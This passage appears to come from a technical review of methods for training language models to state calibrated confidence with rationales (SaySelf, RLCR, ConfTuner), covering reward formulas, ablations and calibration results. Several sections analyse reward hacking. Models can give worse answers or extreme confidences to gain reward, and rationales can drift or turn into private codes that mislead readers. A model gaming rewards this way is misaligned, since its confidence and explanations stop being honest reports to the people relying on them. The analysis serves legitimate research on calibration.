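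Tan and colleagues found partial versions of the same behaviour. On a HotpotQA variant with some of the evidence removed, they compared a correctness-only reward with one that had a doubled Brier penalty. The doubled penalty lowered accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions, from 43% to 23% on medium ones, and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. As the algebra predicts, the model gave up mostly where an honest attempt would earn the least reward. It gave up completely on one set of maths problems, but its accuracy barely changed on another. The algebra shows which behaviour earns the most reward, but whether training produces that behaviour seems to depend on the data and the model.

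Passing both tests doesn't guarantee good accuracy either. One reward that Tan and colleagues approved gives about half as much as RLCR for answers with a low p. It lowered accuracy on the easier problems of the first maths set from 53% to 33%, possibly because its incentive on hard questions is weak.

The second test can also be avoided entirely by training only the confidence. In *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025), the model writes its answer first, and training then treats that answer as fixed. The model can't gain by answering badly, so a proper scoring rule is enough. *Rewarding Doubt* uses the logarithmic rule with no correctness bonus, which would be a very bad choice for training whole replies. The drawback is that this training can't improve the answers.

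### The linear reward

Xu and colleagues compare their formula with a simpler one that gives a reward of c, the stated confidence, for a right answer and −c for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is c(2p − 1). This is highest at c = 1 when p is above 0.5 and at c = 0 when p is below 0.5. The model therefore gets the most reward by stating complete certainty in an answer that is 51% likely to be right and no confidence in one that is 49% likely.

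Unlike SaySelf's formula, this one never rewards a worse answer more than a better one. Its defect is that the confidence indicates only whether the answer is more likely right than wrong.

The bin-free "ECE" in the SaySelf paper has the same defect, because it averages the gaps between confidence and correctness without squaring them. Xu and colleagues therefore train the model with a formula that rewards honest probabilities but evaluate it with one that rewards extreme probabilities.

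### The reasons don't enter the formula

All these formulas depend on the correctness of the answer and the stated confidence, but not on the rationale. Suppose two replies to the question about when the Howard Centre's town was founded both answer 1903 with 70% confidence. One explains that the Centre might be in Welwyn Garden City instead of Letchworth, and the other says that the model is unsure how to define the founding of a town. If 1903 is wrong, SaySelf's formula gives both replies a reward of 0.02 and RLCR's gives both −0.49, even if the model's sampled answers show that it is unsure about the town and not about the definition.

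Reinforcement learning changes the wording of rationales because it makes every part of a high-scoring reply more likely. But it can favour one rationale over another only if the two tend to come with different answers or stated confidences. In both SaySelf and RLCR, the model writes its answer before the rationale, so within a reply the rationale can affect the reward only through the stated confidence.

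RLCR also rewards format, with the same weight as calibration. The format reward checks that the reply contains an uncertainty analysis in the right place, but doesn't check its content. When Damani and colleagues trained on maths problems, the calibration reward improved while the analyses stayed generic and often had no connection to particular steps of the solution. They then added a short round of fine-tuning on 500 analyses written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The maths prompt was also less demanding than the HotpotQA prompt, which included an instruction to be specific, so the reward may not be the only cause, though nothing in it would have corrected the problem.

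### How words can still help

A rationale could increase the reward by making the stated confidence more informative. Suppose a model is 90% likely to be right on half of its questions and 30% likely on the other half. If it can't tell them apart, its best policy under RLCR is to state 60% every time, for an average reward of 0.36. If it can tell them apart and states 90% or 30% accordingly, the average rises to 0.45. Text that helps the model sort the questions can therefore add up to 0.09 per reply on average, so the reward favors keeping it.

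Text could help in this way because a language model does a limited amount of computation for each word it writes. If the number comes straight after the answer, the model has little chance to check the answer first. A rationale gives it more steps, each of which can build on what it has already written. The model might recall that Welwyn Garden City also has a claim to the Howard Centre, compare the two towns and lower its confidence. Without the rationale, the second town might have had little effect on the number.

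This also gives the model some indirect incentive to write accurate rationales. Suppose a model that is 90% likely to be right invents a strong rival answer in its rationale and therefore states 50%. Under RLCR, its expected reward is 0.16 lower than if it had stated 90%, so training makes such rationales rarer. This incentive exists only to the extent that the stated confidence depends on the rationale. If the model would state 90% whatever it had written, inventing a rival answer doesn't lower its reward.

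Even when the stated confidence depends on the rationale, the reward controls only the total amount of doubt the rationale expresses. In the earlier example, a model answers Paris 75% of the time, Marseille 15% and Toulouse 10%. A rationale that gives the remaining 25% to Lyon leads to the same confidence in Paris, and so the same reward.

### How words can drift

A rationale can also improve the stated confidence without informing the reader. A model might learn to write "some details remain ambiguous" before stating 60% and "minor ambiguities are possible" before stating 90%, so that the phrases work as a private code for the confidence. They might be causally faithful, since swapping them could change the number, but they would give the reader nothing to check. A specific phrase can become a code too. If "I am unsure about the date" often comes before a well-judged 30%, training may make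 the model more likely to write it on questions where the date isn't the difficulty.

Alternatively, the model may choose its confidence from the question and answer alone, so that the rationale has no effect on it. Damani and colleagues raise this possibility, citing evidence that chains of thought don't always influence the answers that follow them. Random changes to such a rationale wouldn't lower the reward, so the text could drift far over a long training run. Many training setups include a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which would slow this drift, but RLCR does not.

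How far rationales drift under a confidence reward probably depends on where they start. A model fine-tuned on specific, sample-based rationales already tends to name real alternatives, and relying on the ordinary meaning of what it wrote may be the easiest way for it to reach a good confidence estimate. The formulas don't determine whether this tendency will continue under the reward.

### What a reward for the rationale would have to measure

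To reward faithfulness to the answer distribution, a trainer would need to sample the model's answers and compare them with the rationale. Proper scoring rules extend to this case. Suppose a reader, human or machine, converts the rationale into a list of answers with weights. The trainer then draws one of the model's answers at random and sets the reward to twice that answer's weight in the list, minus the sum of the squares of all the weights. The average reward is highest when the weights match the frequencies of the model's answers.

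For the France question, a rationale with the right weights for Paris, Marseille and Toulouse would score 0.595 on average. One that gives Paris 75% and Lyon 25% would score 0.5, so this measure distinguishes two rationales that every confidence reward scores equally.

However, this score would have a similar loophole. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the model always gives the same answer and lists only that one, so training could raise the score by making the answers less varied, whether or not they are true. Keeping the answers fixed, as Bani-Harouni and colleagues do, would prevent this.

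Xu and colleagues have a rough version of such a measure. They ask GPT-4 to rate from 1 to 10 how well a rationale expresses the uncertainty in a set of sampled replies, but they use the rating only for evaluation. Using it as a training reward would take a lot of compute, since every question would need fresh samples and a call to GPT-4. The model might also learn to write rationales that GPT-4 rates highly even when they misstate the uncertainty.

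Causal faithfulness needs a different measurement, in which the trainer edits the rationale and checks whether the confidence moves in the direction the edit implies. A model that uses stock phrases as a private code for its confidence could pass a crude version of this check, so the edits would have to change the rationale's meaning and not just those phrases.

Neither measurement tests the stated cause of the doubt, such as the suggestion in the "Sky High" example that the model had confused voice roles with screen roles. A trainer could test a stated cause by supplying the missing fact. For example, if the explanation attributes the doubt to not knowing where the Howard Centre is, the trainer could give the model the name of the town and sample its answers again. If the answers now agree, the stated cause was probably real. If they vary as much as before, the doubt had another cause.

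## Experiments that remove parts of SaySelf

None of the confidence rewards depends on what a rationale contains, so only experiments can show whether writing a rationale improves the confidence estimate that follows. In 2024, Xu and colleagues trained several versions of Mistral-7B, each lacking one part of SaySelf, and compared them with the full version. These experiments, called ablations, are the main evidence for the claim that rationales improve calibration.

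All training used HotpotQA. The tests used new HotpotQA questions and five datasets not used in training: TruthfulQA (questions that invite common false answers), StrategyQA (true/false questions that take several steps), FEVER (claims to check against Wikipedia), HaluEval (a test for made-up facts) and ParaRel (the same facts asked about in different wordings). All figures are averages over three runs.

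There were four ablations:

- fine-tuning on answers and confidences, without rationales;
- fine-tuning on answers alone, without rationales or confidences;
- fine-tuning on everything, but with no reinforcement learning (RL) afterwards;
- the full training, but with the linear reward in place of the squared one.

Xu and colleagues also compared SaySelf with six other methods. Three estimate Mistral's confidence without fine-tuning it, by prompting it for a score from 1 to 10, prompting it to judge whether its answer is correct, or measuring how often its sampled answers agree. The other three fine-tune it without rationales, using R-Tuning's "sure" and "unsure" labels, agreement among samples, or the average accuracy on a group of similar questions.

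### Without rationales, and without RL

The table shows calibration error, which Xu and colleagues report as ECE, and AUROC for the full method and two of the ablations.

| Test set | Error, full | Error, no rationales | Error, no RL | AUROC, full | AUROC, no rationales | AUROC, no RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.356 | 0.375 | 0.370 | 0.716 | 0.493 | 0.652 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.337 | 0.361 | 0.389 | 0.611 | 0.495 | 0.568 |
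| StrategyQA | 0.391 | 0.394 | 0.395 | 0.607 | 0.457 | 0.591 |
| FEVER | 0.370 | 0.385 | 0.390 | 0.648 | 0.483 | 0.580 |
| HaluEval | 0.266 | 0.429 | 0.280 | 0.732 | 0.489 | 0.593 |
| ParaRel | 0.327 | 0.473 | 0.363 | 0.682 | 0.485 | 0.600 |

Removing the rationales raised the error on all six test sets. It rose by about 0.15 on HaluEval and ParaRel, but by 0.024 or less on the other four, with the increase on StrategyQA only 0.003. Xu and colleagues report significance tests against the six other methods but not against the ablations, so the small differences could be noise.

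AUROC changed far more. It ranged from 0.61 to 0.73 with the full method and fell below 0.5 on all six sets without rationales. Five of the six values were within 0.02 of 0.5, which is chance level, so the stated confidence was useless for picking out wrong answers, though not misleading. If this comparison is sound, rationales account for all of SaySelf's ability to separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

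Removing RL did less damage. The error rose by 0.004 to 0.052, and AUROC fell by 0.016 (StrategyQA) to 0.139 (HaluEval). Fine-tuning with rationales alone therefore beat chance on all six datasets, and adding RL improved the ordering of the confidences on every one, as Xu and colleagues had intended.

The choice of reward mattered more than whether there was any RL. With the linear reward, which favors stating either complete certainty or none, AUROC dropped to between 0.49 and 0.51, well below the version with no RL. The error on HotpotQA rose to 0.613. This version got 37% of HotpotQA answers right, so always claiming complete certainty would have given an error of 0.629. On four of the other five datasets, the error was also within about 0.03 of what constant certainty would give, so the model seems to have learned to state the extreme confidence that the linear reward favors.

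### Accuracy, and the other six methods

The squared reward can favour wrong answers, so accuracy also needs checking. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, adding RL to fine-tuning lowered accuracy by about one point on HotpotQA, FEVER and HaluEval, and raised it by about one point on ParaRel, six on StrategyQA and seven on TruthfulQA. The linear reward, which never favours a worse answer, gave slightly higher accuracy than the squared one on five of the six datasets. The gaps are between 0.3 and 3.7 points, too small to attribute confidently to the flaw in the squared reward.

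SaySelf had lower error and higher AUROC than the other methods on all six datasets. Its lead in error is often small. On HotpotQA, SaySelf's error was 0.356, compared with 0.360 for the method that trains on group accuracy, although that method's AUROC was 0.504. SaySelf's lead in AUROC is more convincing, at 0.05 or more on every dataset except TruthfulQA, where it is 0.013.

However, one of the prompting baselines was a poor test of what prompting can do. When the untrained Mistral model simply gave its answer a score, its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.322, meaning it tended to score its wrong answers higher than its right ones. Its accuracy was also only 16%, compared with 33% under the other two prompting methods.

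Either prompting or the models have also improved since then. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.956 for a DeepSeek model and 0.937 for a Sonnet model when the models wrote a confidence beside each answer, without any confidence training. The test used only 99 trivia questions, and DeepSeek got about nine of them wrong, so the exact values mean little. Still, SaySelf's lead over prompting was measured on a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, and there is little reason to expect the same lead on current models.

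Xu and colleagues repeated part of the comparison on Llama 3 8B, using HotpotQA, FEVER and HaluEval. SaySelf again had the lowest error, at 0.330, 0.384 and 0.243. The closest competitor, training on sample agreement, had 0.353, 0.394 and 0.303. Accuracy was 43%, 61% and 86%. These results show that SaySelf's lower error isn't specific to Mistral. But they include no AUROC or ablations, so the evidence on what each part contributes comes from only one model.

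### Questions that have no answer

Another test used a version of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, in which some questions can't be answered. If a model's confidence reflects the limits of its knowledge, it should be lower on those questions. SaySelf's average confidence was 0.741 on answerable questions and 0.496 on unanswerable ones, a gap of 0.244. The next largest gap was 0.130, from asking untrained Mistral whether its answer was correct. Training on group accuracy produced almost no gap.

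This result is useful because the confidence responds to something that HotpotQA training never showed the model directly. But 50% is very high for questions on which every answer is wrong. Sample agreement gave those questions an average confidence of 0.232, the lowest of any method, though it was also much less confident on the answerable ones. Xu and colleagues didn't run the ablations on this test, so we can't tell whether the gap comes from the rationales, RL or the confidence labels.

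### What the error figures measure

The formula that Xu and colleagues print for ECE, the average gap per answer without bins, is easy to beat with a trick. Suppose a model is right on a share a of its answers and states the same confidence c every time. Its score is:

a(1 − c) + (1 − a)c

This is a straight line in c, so the lowest score is at one end. A model that is right less than half the time gets its lowest score, equal to its accuracy, by stating zero confidence, while one that is right more than half the time gets its lowest score, equal to its error rate, by stating full confidence. The table applies this to SaySelf's answers.

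| Test set | Accuracy | Best constant confidence | Score of that constant | SaySelf's reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.3585 | 0 | 0.3585 | 0.3558 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.5353 | 1 | 0.4647 | 0.3368 |
| StrategyQA | 0.5956 | 1 | 0.4044 | 0.3907 |
| FEVER | 0.5393 | 1 | 0.4607 | 0.3704 |
| HaluEval | 0.8425 | 1 | 0.1575 | 0.2661 |
| ParaRel | 0.6319 | 1 | 0.3681 | 0.3272 |

On HotpotQA, its training dataset, SaySelf would be only 0.003 better than a model that gives the same answers with zero confidence in all of them. On HaluEval, it would be clearly worse than a model that is always certain. It would clearly beat a model with constant confidence on TruthfulQA and FEVER, and by less on ParaRel and StrategyQA.

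All of this assumes that the code follows the printed formula. Xu and colleagues published notes with their code that list evaluate.py as the source of the results tables but don't define the measure. The tables allow a rough check because some versions of the model had an AUROC of about 0.5. In those versions, right and wrong answers should have had about the same average confidence, so the printed formula allows only a narrow range of scores.

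On TruthfulQA, the version without rationales was right 49.64% of the time. If its average confidence c were the same on right and wrong answers, the printed formula would give 0.4964 + 0.0072c, which is between 0.496 and 0.504 for any c. The reported score is 0.361. For the formula to give that score, average confidence would have to be at least 27 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, but the AUROC of 0.495 indicates that right answers did not usually get the higher confidence. A very strange distribution of confidences could produce both results, but that is implausible. The ordinary binned error could easily be 0.361 if, for example, the model stated about 86% confidence on average and was right half the time.

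Other reported calibration errors are also too low to fit the printed formula and the reported AUROC. On FEVER, the error for the version without rationales would have to be at least 0.485, but it is reported as 0.385. On TruthfulQA, the error for the method that trains on group accuracy would have to be at least 0.443, but it is reported as 0.364. The figures are therefore probably ordinary binned ECE, and the printed formula is probably a mistake, unless the error and the AUROC were computed from different sets of confidences. Only checking the script would show which explanation is right.

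If the figures are ordinary ECE, the comparison with constant confidence changes but is still unfavorable to SaySelf. A model that stated 36% for every HotpotQA answer would have an ECE of zero, whereas SaySelf's is 0.356. Since SaySelf's accuracy is 36%, its average stated confidence was probably around 71%. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.357 for an untrained model on factual questions, and 0.036 after RL for verbalized confidence. The models and prompts differ, so the match between 0.356 and 0.357 is a coincidence, but SaySelf left far more error than the 0.036 reached with RL. On either reading of the measure, SaySelf was better calibrated than its competitors but still badly calibrated on the kind of question it trained on.

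Differences in accuracy also complicate the comparison between versions. For an overconfident model, ECE is roughly average confidence minus accuracy, so a more accurate version looks better calibrated even if its stated confidence is unchanged. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, argue for controlling accuracy when comparing the calibration of different models, and SaySelf's ablations need the same control. Removing the rationales lowered accuracy by 17 points on StrategyQA and by 4 to 8 points on the four other datasets outside HotpotQA. This left accuracy on StrategyQA at 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing on true/false questions. Untrained Mistral also scored below 50% there, so the text check may have missed correct answers in an unexpected format, which would distort the calibration figures too.

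### A rerun on three other models

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) reran SaySelf as a baseline in *ConfTuner*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B on SaySelf's published training data, then tested the models on five datasets. They calculated ECE in the ordinary way, with ten bins. Their own method, also called ConfTuner, trains the confidence without rationales.

Its training signal is a version of the Brier score. After the model writes an answer and begins its confidence sentence, the penalty is the average squared error over every number it could write next, weighted by the probability it gives each number. If the answer is wrong and the model is 70% likely to write "90%" and 30% likely to write "20%", the penalty is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.04, or about 0.58. It would drop to 0.04 if the model were certain to write "20%". Over many answers, the penalty is lowest when the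 model always writes the level closest to its true chance of being right. The only label needed is whether each answer was correct.

On HotpotQA the results were:

| Base model | ECE, untrained | ECE, SaySelf data | ECE, ConfTuner | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, SaySelf data | AUROC, ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 | 0.336 | 0.041 | 0.688 | 0.660 | 0.738 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 | 0.540 | 0.421 | 0.686 | 0.697 | 0.718 |
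| Ministral-8B | 0.677 | 0.554 | 0.103 | 0.520 | 0.648 | 0.791 |

Training on SaySelf's data lowered ECE by about 0.03 on each of the three models, averaged over the five test sets, but it clearly improved AUROC only on Ministral, whose untrained confidence was close to useless. Average AUROC stayed at 0.592 on Llama, rose from 0.616 to 0.619 on Qwen, and from 0.522 to 0.574 on Ministral. On Llama, ECE got worse on grade-school maths (0.190 to 0.222) and trivia (0.190 to 0.219). Accuracy on HotpotQA hardly changed on any of the models. When the trained models had to write "high", "medium" or "low" instead of a percentage, SaySelf's data raised average AUROC by 0.015 to 0.027.

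These gains are much smaller than the original paper's, but the setups differed too much to call this a failed replication. Li and colleagues describe retraining on the published dataset and do not mention SaySelf's RL stage. That dataset describes Mistral-7B's uncertainty, so it trains Llama and Qwen to report another model's uncertainty. The researchers also gave every method the same prompt, which asks for an answer of one or two sentences followed by a confidence. Its worked examples contain no rationale, so a model that copied them would have left the rationale out.

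The rerun should therefore be compared with the original version that had no RL. That version had an AUROC of 0.652 on HotpotQA, and the rerun had AUROCs between 0.648 and 0.697. By this comparison, fine-tuning on the data led to similar AUROCs in both papers. The improvement over the untrained models differed because the untrained Llama and Qwen models in the rerun already had AUROCs of about 0.69, while the untrained Mistral in the original had 0.322 when it scored its own answers.

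ConfTuner did better than SaySelf's data on HotpotQA in every cell of the table. It used 2,000 training questions with one answer each, while SaySelf used nine million sampled replies. Li and colleagues report that training took four minutes, compared with 120 for SaySelf. ConfTuner's one clear weakness was Qwen, where the ECE stayed at 0.421. It also failed with Ministral on StrategyQA, where its AUROC was 0.515, compared with 0.556 for SaySelf's data.

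### A weak control

Xu and colleagues found that confidence training without rationales gave an AUROC of 0.493 on HotpotQA. That result is unusually low, so it doesn't show that rationales are close to essential. ConfTuner's AUROCs on the same dataset were between 0.72 and 0.79, Hager and colleagues' models reached about 0.7 without rationales, and Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to give useful confidence percentages using much cruder labels.

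Two results in the SaySelf tables call for caution. The version trained on answers and confidences, without rationales, did much worse on HotpotQA than R-Tuning, which had an AUROC of 0.653. This is strange because R-Tuning also uses no rationales and has only two confidence levels instead of ten. Stranger still, the version trained on answers alone had a higher AUROC than the version trained on answers and confidences on all six datasets, by between 0.03 and 0.12. A fault in the second version's training or in how it produced its scores is a more likely explanation than the confidence labels making its confidence less informative.

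It is also unclear whether the version without rationales was trained with RL. Xu and colleagues describe the removal as a change to the fine-tuning stage, which suggests that RL still followed. In that case, the reward raised AUROC on every dataset when rationales were present but failed to lift it above chance on any dataset without them, even though a correct confidence earns the same reward either way. If there was no RL, that version should be compared with the one that had rationales but no RL. AUROC would still be higher with rationales on all six datasets, but so would calibration error on TruthfulQA, StrategyQA and FEVER.

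Training on confidence labels that barely vary can also produce scores that separate right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, as in the failed first attempt in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. This can't fully explain SaySelf's result, because the data with rationales came from the same pipeline and produced an AUROC of 0.652 without RL. But such labels might be harder to learn from when the confidence score comes straight after the answer, without a sentence of doubt before it that the model can base the score on.

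Other experiments make it doubtful that the model needs the room a rationale gives it to work out its confidence, which is one possible defence of the ablation. Before training, the Gemma model from the failed attempt had an AUROC of 0.554 for its stated confidence on trivia questions. A simple classifier that read one of the model's middle layers at the last word of the answer reached 0.837. Li and colleagues trained a single linear layer on Llama's final internal state, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and got 0.736 on HotpotQA. Both models' internal states contained a good deal of information about whether the answer was right as soon as it was finished, but the models hadn't been trained to state it.

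In *When Words Fall Short*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the SaySelf team, trained a second model to judge the first model's replies. On HotpotQA, the judge's AUROC was 0.161 higher than that of the confidence stated by a model trained to do so with RL. A judge given replies that included a written analysis of the model's own confidence did worse on most measures than a judge given ordinary reasoning. They suggest that the analysis may dilute the useful signals in the reasoning. The two sets of replies came from differently trained models, so the analysis may not have caused the difference, but there is no sign here that an uncertainty analysis adds information that the reply lacked.

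In medicine, *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) found a similar result when it compared fine-tuning on diagnoses alone with fine-tuning on diagnoses plus machine-written explanations. Training on diagnoses alone scored 0.504 on the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of how well the predictions picked out the true cases, while the versions with explanations scored 0.313 and 0.306. This shows that training on labels alone can be a strong competitor, but it is weak evidence about SaySelf's rationales, because the explanations in this study argue for a diagnosis instead of describing doubts about it.

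SaySelf's rationales may still be useful. With this data, this base model and about an hour of training, the version with rationales ended up with far better confidence estimates than the one without, and a benefit from thinking in words could explain part of that difference. But the version without rationales performed much worse than confidence training usually does, so the ablation probably overstates what rationales contribute, perhaps by a lot. A better control would be easy to run, because Xu and colleagues have published the fine-tuning file for each version, including the one with confidences and no rationales. Anyone could put the versions with and without rationales through the same RL stage, check that the control beats chance, and measure the remaining difference.

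## Later training experiments with reasoning about uncertainty

Damani and colleagues (2025, later cited as an ICLR 2026 conference paper) made a more informative comparison than SaySelf's ablation. They used RLCR, which rewards correct answers and subtracts a Brier penalty on the stated confidence. They found that this reward improves calibration far more than the written analysis does. But they never trained a model on real questions without the analysis, so it is still unclear how much the training depends on the analysis.

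### Training on questions with missing evidence

RLCR starts from Qwen2.5-7B, an open text predictor with 7 billion parameters and no assistant tuning. The prompt specifies four marked parts in order: thinking, an answer, an analysis of the uncertainty, and a confidence between 0 and 1. For HotpotQA, it also says that the analysis should point out where the reasoning could be wrong or the question ambiguous, mention approaches that would lead to other answers, and avoid generic statements, without trying to repair the answer. During training, the model writes 32 replies to each question.

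HotpotQA normally supplies ten paragraphs with each question, two of which contain the facts needed to answer it. Damani and colleagues split 20,000 training questions into three equal groups. They kept both of those paragraphs in one group, removed one in another and removed both in the third, leaving eight paragraphs with every question. The model therefore has to supply missing facts from memory or guess in two thirds of the questions.

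One such question asks for the nationality of Jacques Sernas, an actor in *Fugitive in Trieste*. The eight paragraphs describe seven other films and a television episode in which he appeared, but none gives his nationality. The RLCR model answered "French" with a confidence of 0.4. According to its analysis, he appeared in French and Italian films and might have ties to both countries, but the text doesn't state his nationality. The untrained model answered "Italian" with a confidence of 0.8, and a model trained only for correctness (RLVR) answered "American". The reference answer is "Lithuanian-born French", so all three answers were wrong under exact matching, but a reader could have learned which fact to look up only from the RLCR model's reply.

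The RLVR model had not learned to state a confidence, so the researchers added a sentence after its answer to prompt it for a number. They also estimated its confidence in four other ways. Two used a second 7-billion-parameter model as a classifier, trained to predict whether a reply was right. The third used a linear probe, a much simpler classifier applied to the RLVR model's final layer. The fourth used the average probability the RLVR model gave the words of its answer.

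| Source of the confidence | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, six other datasets | ECE, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model's statement | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| RLVR model's statement | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Classifier, cross-entropy loss | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Classifier, Brier loss | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
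| Answer probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| RLCR model's statement | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR was almost as accurate as RLVR on HotpotQA (62.1% compared with 63.0%) and more accurate on the other datasets (56.2% compared with 53.9%), so the confidence reward did little or no harm to accuracy. The HotpotQA test questions kept both paragraphs needed to answer them. RLCR's AUROC was higher (0.80) on held-out questions with paragraphs removed, as in training, probably because missing evidence is easy to notice.

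RLCR's ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA is excellent, but its average of 0.21 on the other datasets is still large. A model that always stated 56% confidence, RLCR's average accuracy on those datasets, would have an average ECE of 0.23. RLCR was right on 12% of the obscure factual questions in SimpleQA, with an ECE of 0.34, and on 91% of the everyday questions in CommonsenseQA, with an ECE of 0.30. Its stated confidence therefore probably averaged around 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA, a difference in the right direction but much too small.

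The ability to tell right answers from wrong ones within a dataset carries over better. RLCR's AUROC was above 0.7 on four of the six datasets, while the RLVR model's was 0.50 on all six. The RLVR model still had a lower ECE (0.09) than RLCR on CommonsenseQA, because it always gave near-certain confidence and happened to be right 91% of the time on that dataset.

The results on two other models were similar but weaker on HotpotQA. RLCR's AUROC there was 0.58 with both models, compared with RLVR's 0.51 with OLMo-2-7B and 0.53 with Qwen3-8B. On the other datasets, RLCR reached 0.65 and 0.71.

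### The reward and the analysis, separated

To find out where the gains came from, Damani and colleagues tested the Qwen2.5 models trained with RLCR and RLVR with and without a prompt that asked for an uncertainty analysis. Length is in tokens, which are words or word fragments.

| Confidence reward in training | Analysis at test time | ECE, HotpotQA | Brier, HotpotQA | Tokens, HotpotQA | ECE, other datasets | Brier, other datasets | Tokens, other datasets |
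|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 300 |
| yes | no | 0.09 | 0.23 | 113 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 179 |
| no | yes | 0.34 | 0.35 | 224 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 221 |
| no | no | 0.37 | 0.37 | 92 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 142 |

On HotpotQA, the confidence reward lowered ECE by about 0.3 whether or not the model wrote an analysis. The analysis lowered ECE by 0.06 in the model trained with the confidence reward and by 0.03 in the model trained without it. On the other datasets, the reward lowered ECE by 0.18 to 0.20, and the analysis by 0.05 to 0.07. Asking an overconfident model to write about its uncertainty therefore does little by itself to improve calibration. The analysis more than doubled the length of RLCR's replies on HotpotQA.

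But ECE may understate the effect of the analysis. A model that stated 62% for every HotpotQA answer would have a Brier score of about 0.236. RLCR scored 0.23 without the analysis, hardly better than that constant, and 0.21 with it. On the other datasets, a constant 56% would score about 0.246. RLCR scored 0.26 without the analysis, which is worse than the constant, and 0.21 with it, which is better. Some of the difference comes from the lower ECE, and the figures are rounded, but they suggest that the analysis helps the model tell its right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC would measure this directly, but Damani and colleagues don't report it for this comparison.

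The larger problem is that the two RLCR rows come from the same model. In training, it learned to write an analysis before its confidence, and at test time it was told to leave the analysis out. This could bias the result in either direction. The model may give worse confidence numbers without the analysis than a model trained to state them directly, which would exaggerate the value of the analysis. But writing thousands of analyses in training may also have taught the model to judge its answers, and it could keep that skill when it stops writing them. The test would then understate their value.

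Leaving out the analysis also doesn't remove all written doubt. In the Sernas example, the model had already written in its thinking before answering that the text gave no direct information about his nationality, and the analysis mostly repeats this. A version without the analysis could still base its confidence on such remarks.

The obvious fix is to train a second model with the same reward but no analysis. Damani and colleagues trained a model without the analysis only in their five-option guessing game, where it reached an ECE of 0.02. There is little to analyse in that game, and they didn't train a version with an analysis for comparison.

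Another group has come close to running the missing experiment on real questions. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* describes a reward of 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence, which is RLCR's formula multiplied out. The model reasons, answers and then states its confidence, with no separate analysis step. Training lowered ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. A constant confidence of 36% would have a Brier score of 0.23, so the model clearly learned to tell some of its right answers from its wrong ones. These results show that RLCR's reward can work well without a separate analysis, but not whether an analysis would have helped further, because the paper used a different model and different factual questions.

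### Better analyses for mathematics

One maths problem shows how generic RLCR's analyses were in that domain. Five friends watch films in overlapping groups, and the task is to count the different films. The model subtracted the repeat counts of the films that all five had watched together, then wrongly assumed this also covered the films shared by smaller groups, so it answered 71 instead of 63. In its analysis, the model described the approach as reasonable and attributed any uncertainty to the wording of the problem, so a reader who checked the wording would have missed the mistake. The model then stated a confidence of 0.6.

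To get better analyses for the warm-up, Damani and colleagues gave 500 problems and the base model's solutions to DeepSeek-R1. It checked each step in order, writing in the first person as if the solution were its own, and didn't state a confidence. The base model learned to reproduce these checks after its own solutions, and then RLCR training began.

| Training | Accuracy, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, maths | Accuracy, other domains | AUROC, other domains | ECE, other domains |
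|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Warm-up, then RLCR | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Warm-up, then RLCR, with one extra line in the test prompt | 72.5% | 0.75 | 0.09 | 49.8% | 0.62 | 0.21 |

The rise in AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78 is the best evidence in these experiments that the content of the analysis matters, because the reward was the same in both cases and the warm-up used only 500 examples, compared with 15,000 training problems. But DeepSeek-R1's texts check a solution more than they describe uncertainty, so the benefit may come from checking the work. The experiments also lacked a control warmed up on 500 solutions without analyses. A separate classifier also reached 0.78 on the RLVR model's solutions, which contain no analysis, so the information was available in the solutions and the warm-up may have helped the model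 extract it.

When the researchers read the replies behind the drop in accuracy on other domains, they found that the model often worked out the right answer and then put an arbitrary number in the answer section. The drop had at first looked like catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases old skills. They added a line to the prompt telling the model not to put arbitrary numbers in the answer section on questions unrelated to maths, and accuracy recovered to 49.8%. AUROC on those domains then fell from 0.66 to 0.62, perhaps because the arbitrary numbers had been easy to recognize as wrong.

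### Repeated analyses and competing answers

Damani and colleagues also kept an answer fixed and had the model write several analyses of it, each with its own confidence. The confidences usually differed little, and averaging them modestly improved the Brier score across seven datasets. They take the small spread as a sign of consistency, and readers can indeed expect a similar number each time. But a model that ignored its analyses and chose the number from the answer alone would also produce a small spread.

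A related check adds up the model's average confidence in each of the different answers it gives to the same question. Only one answer can be right, so the total should be at most 100%. If the model sometimes answers Paris, with an average confidence of 75%, and sometimes Marseille, with an average of 60%, the total is 135%, which is too high. RLCR's totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA and exceeded it on other datasets, though by less than RLVR's did.

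These excess sums suggest that the model favours whichever answer it has just written. If so, its rationales are also likely to understate the case for other answers.

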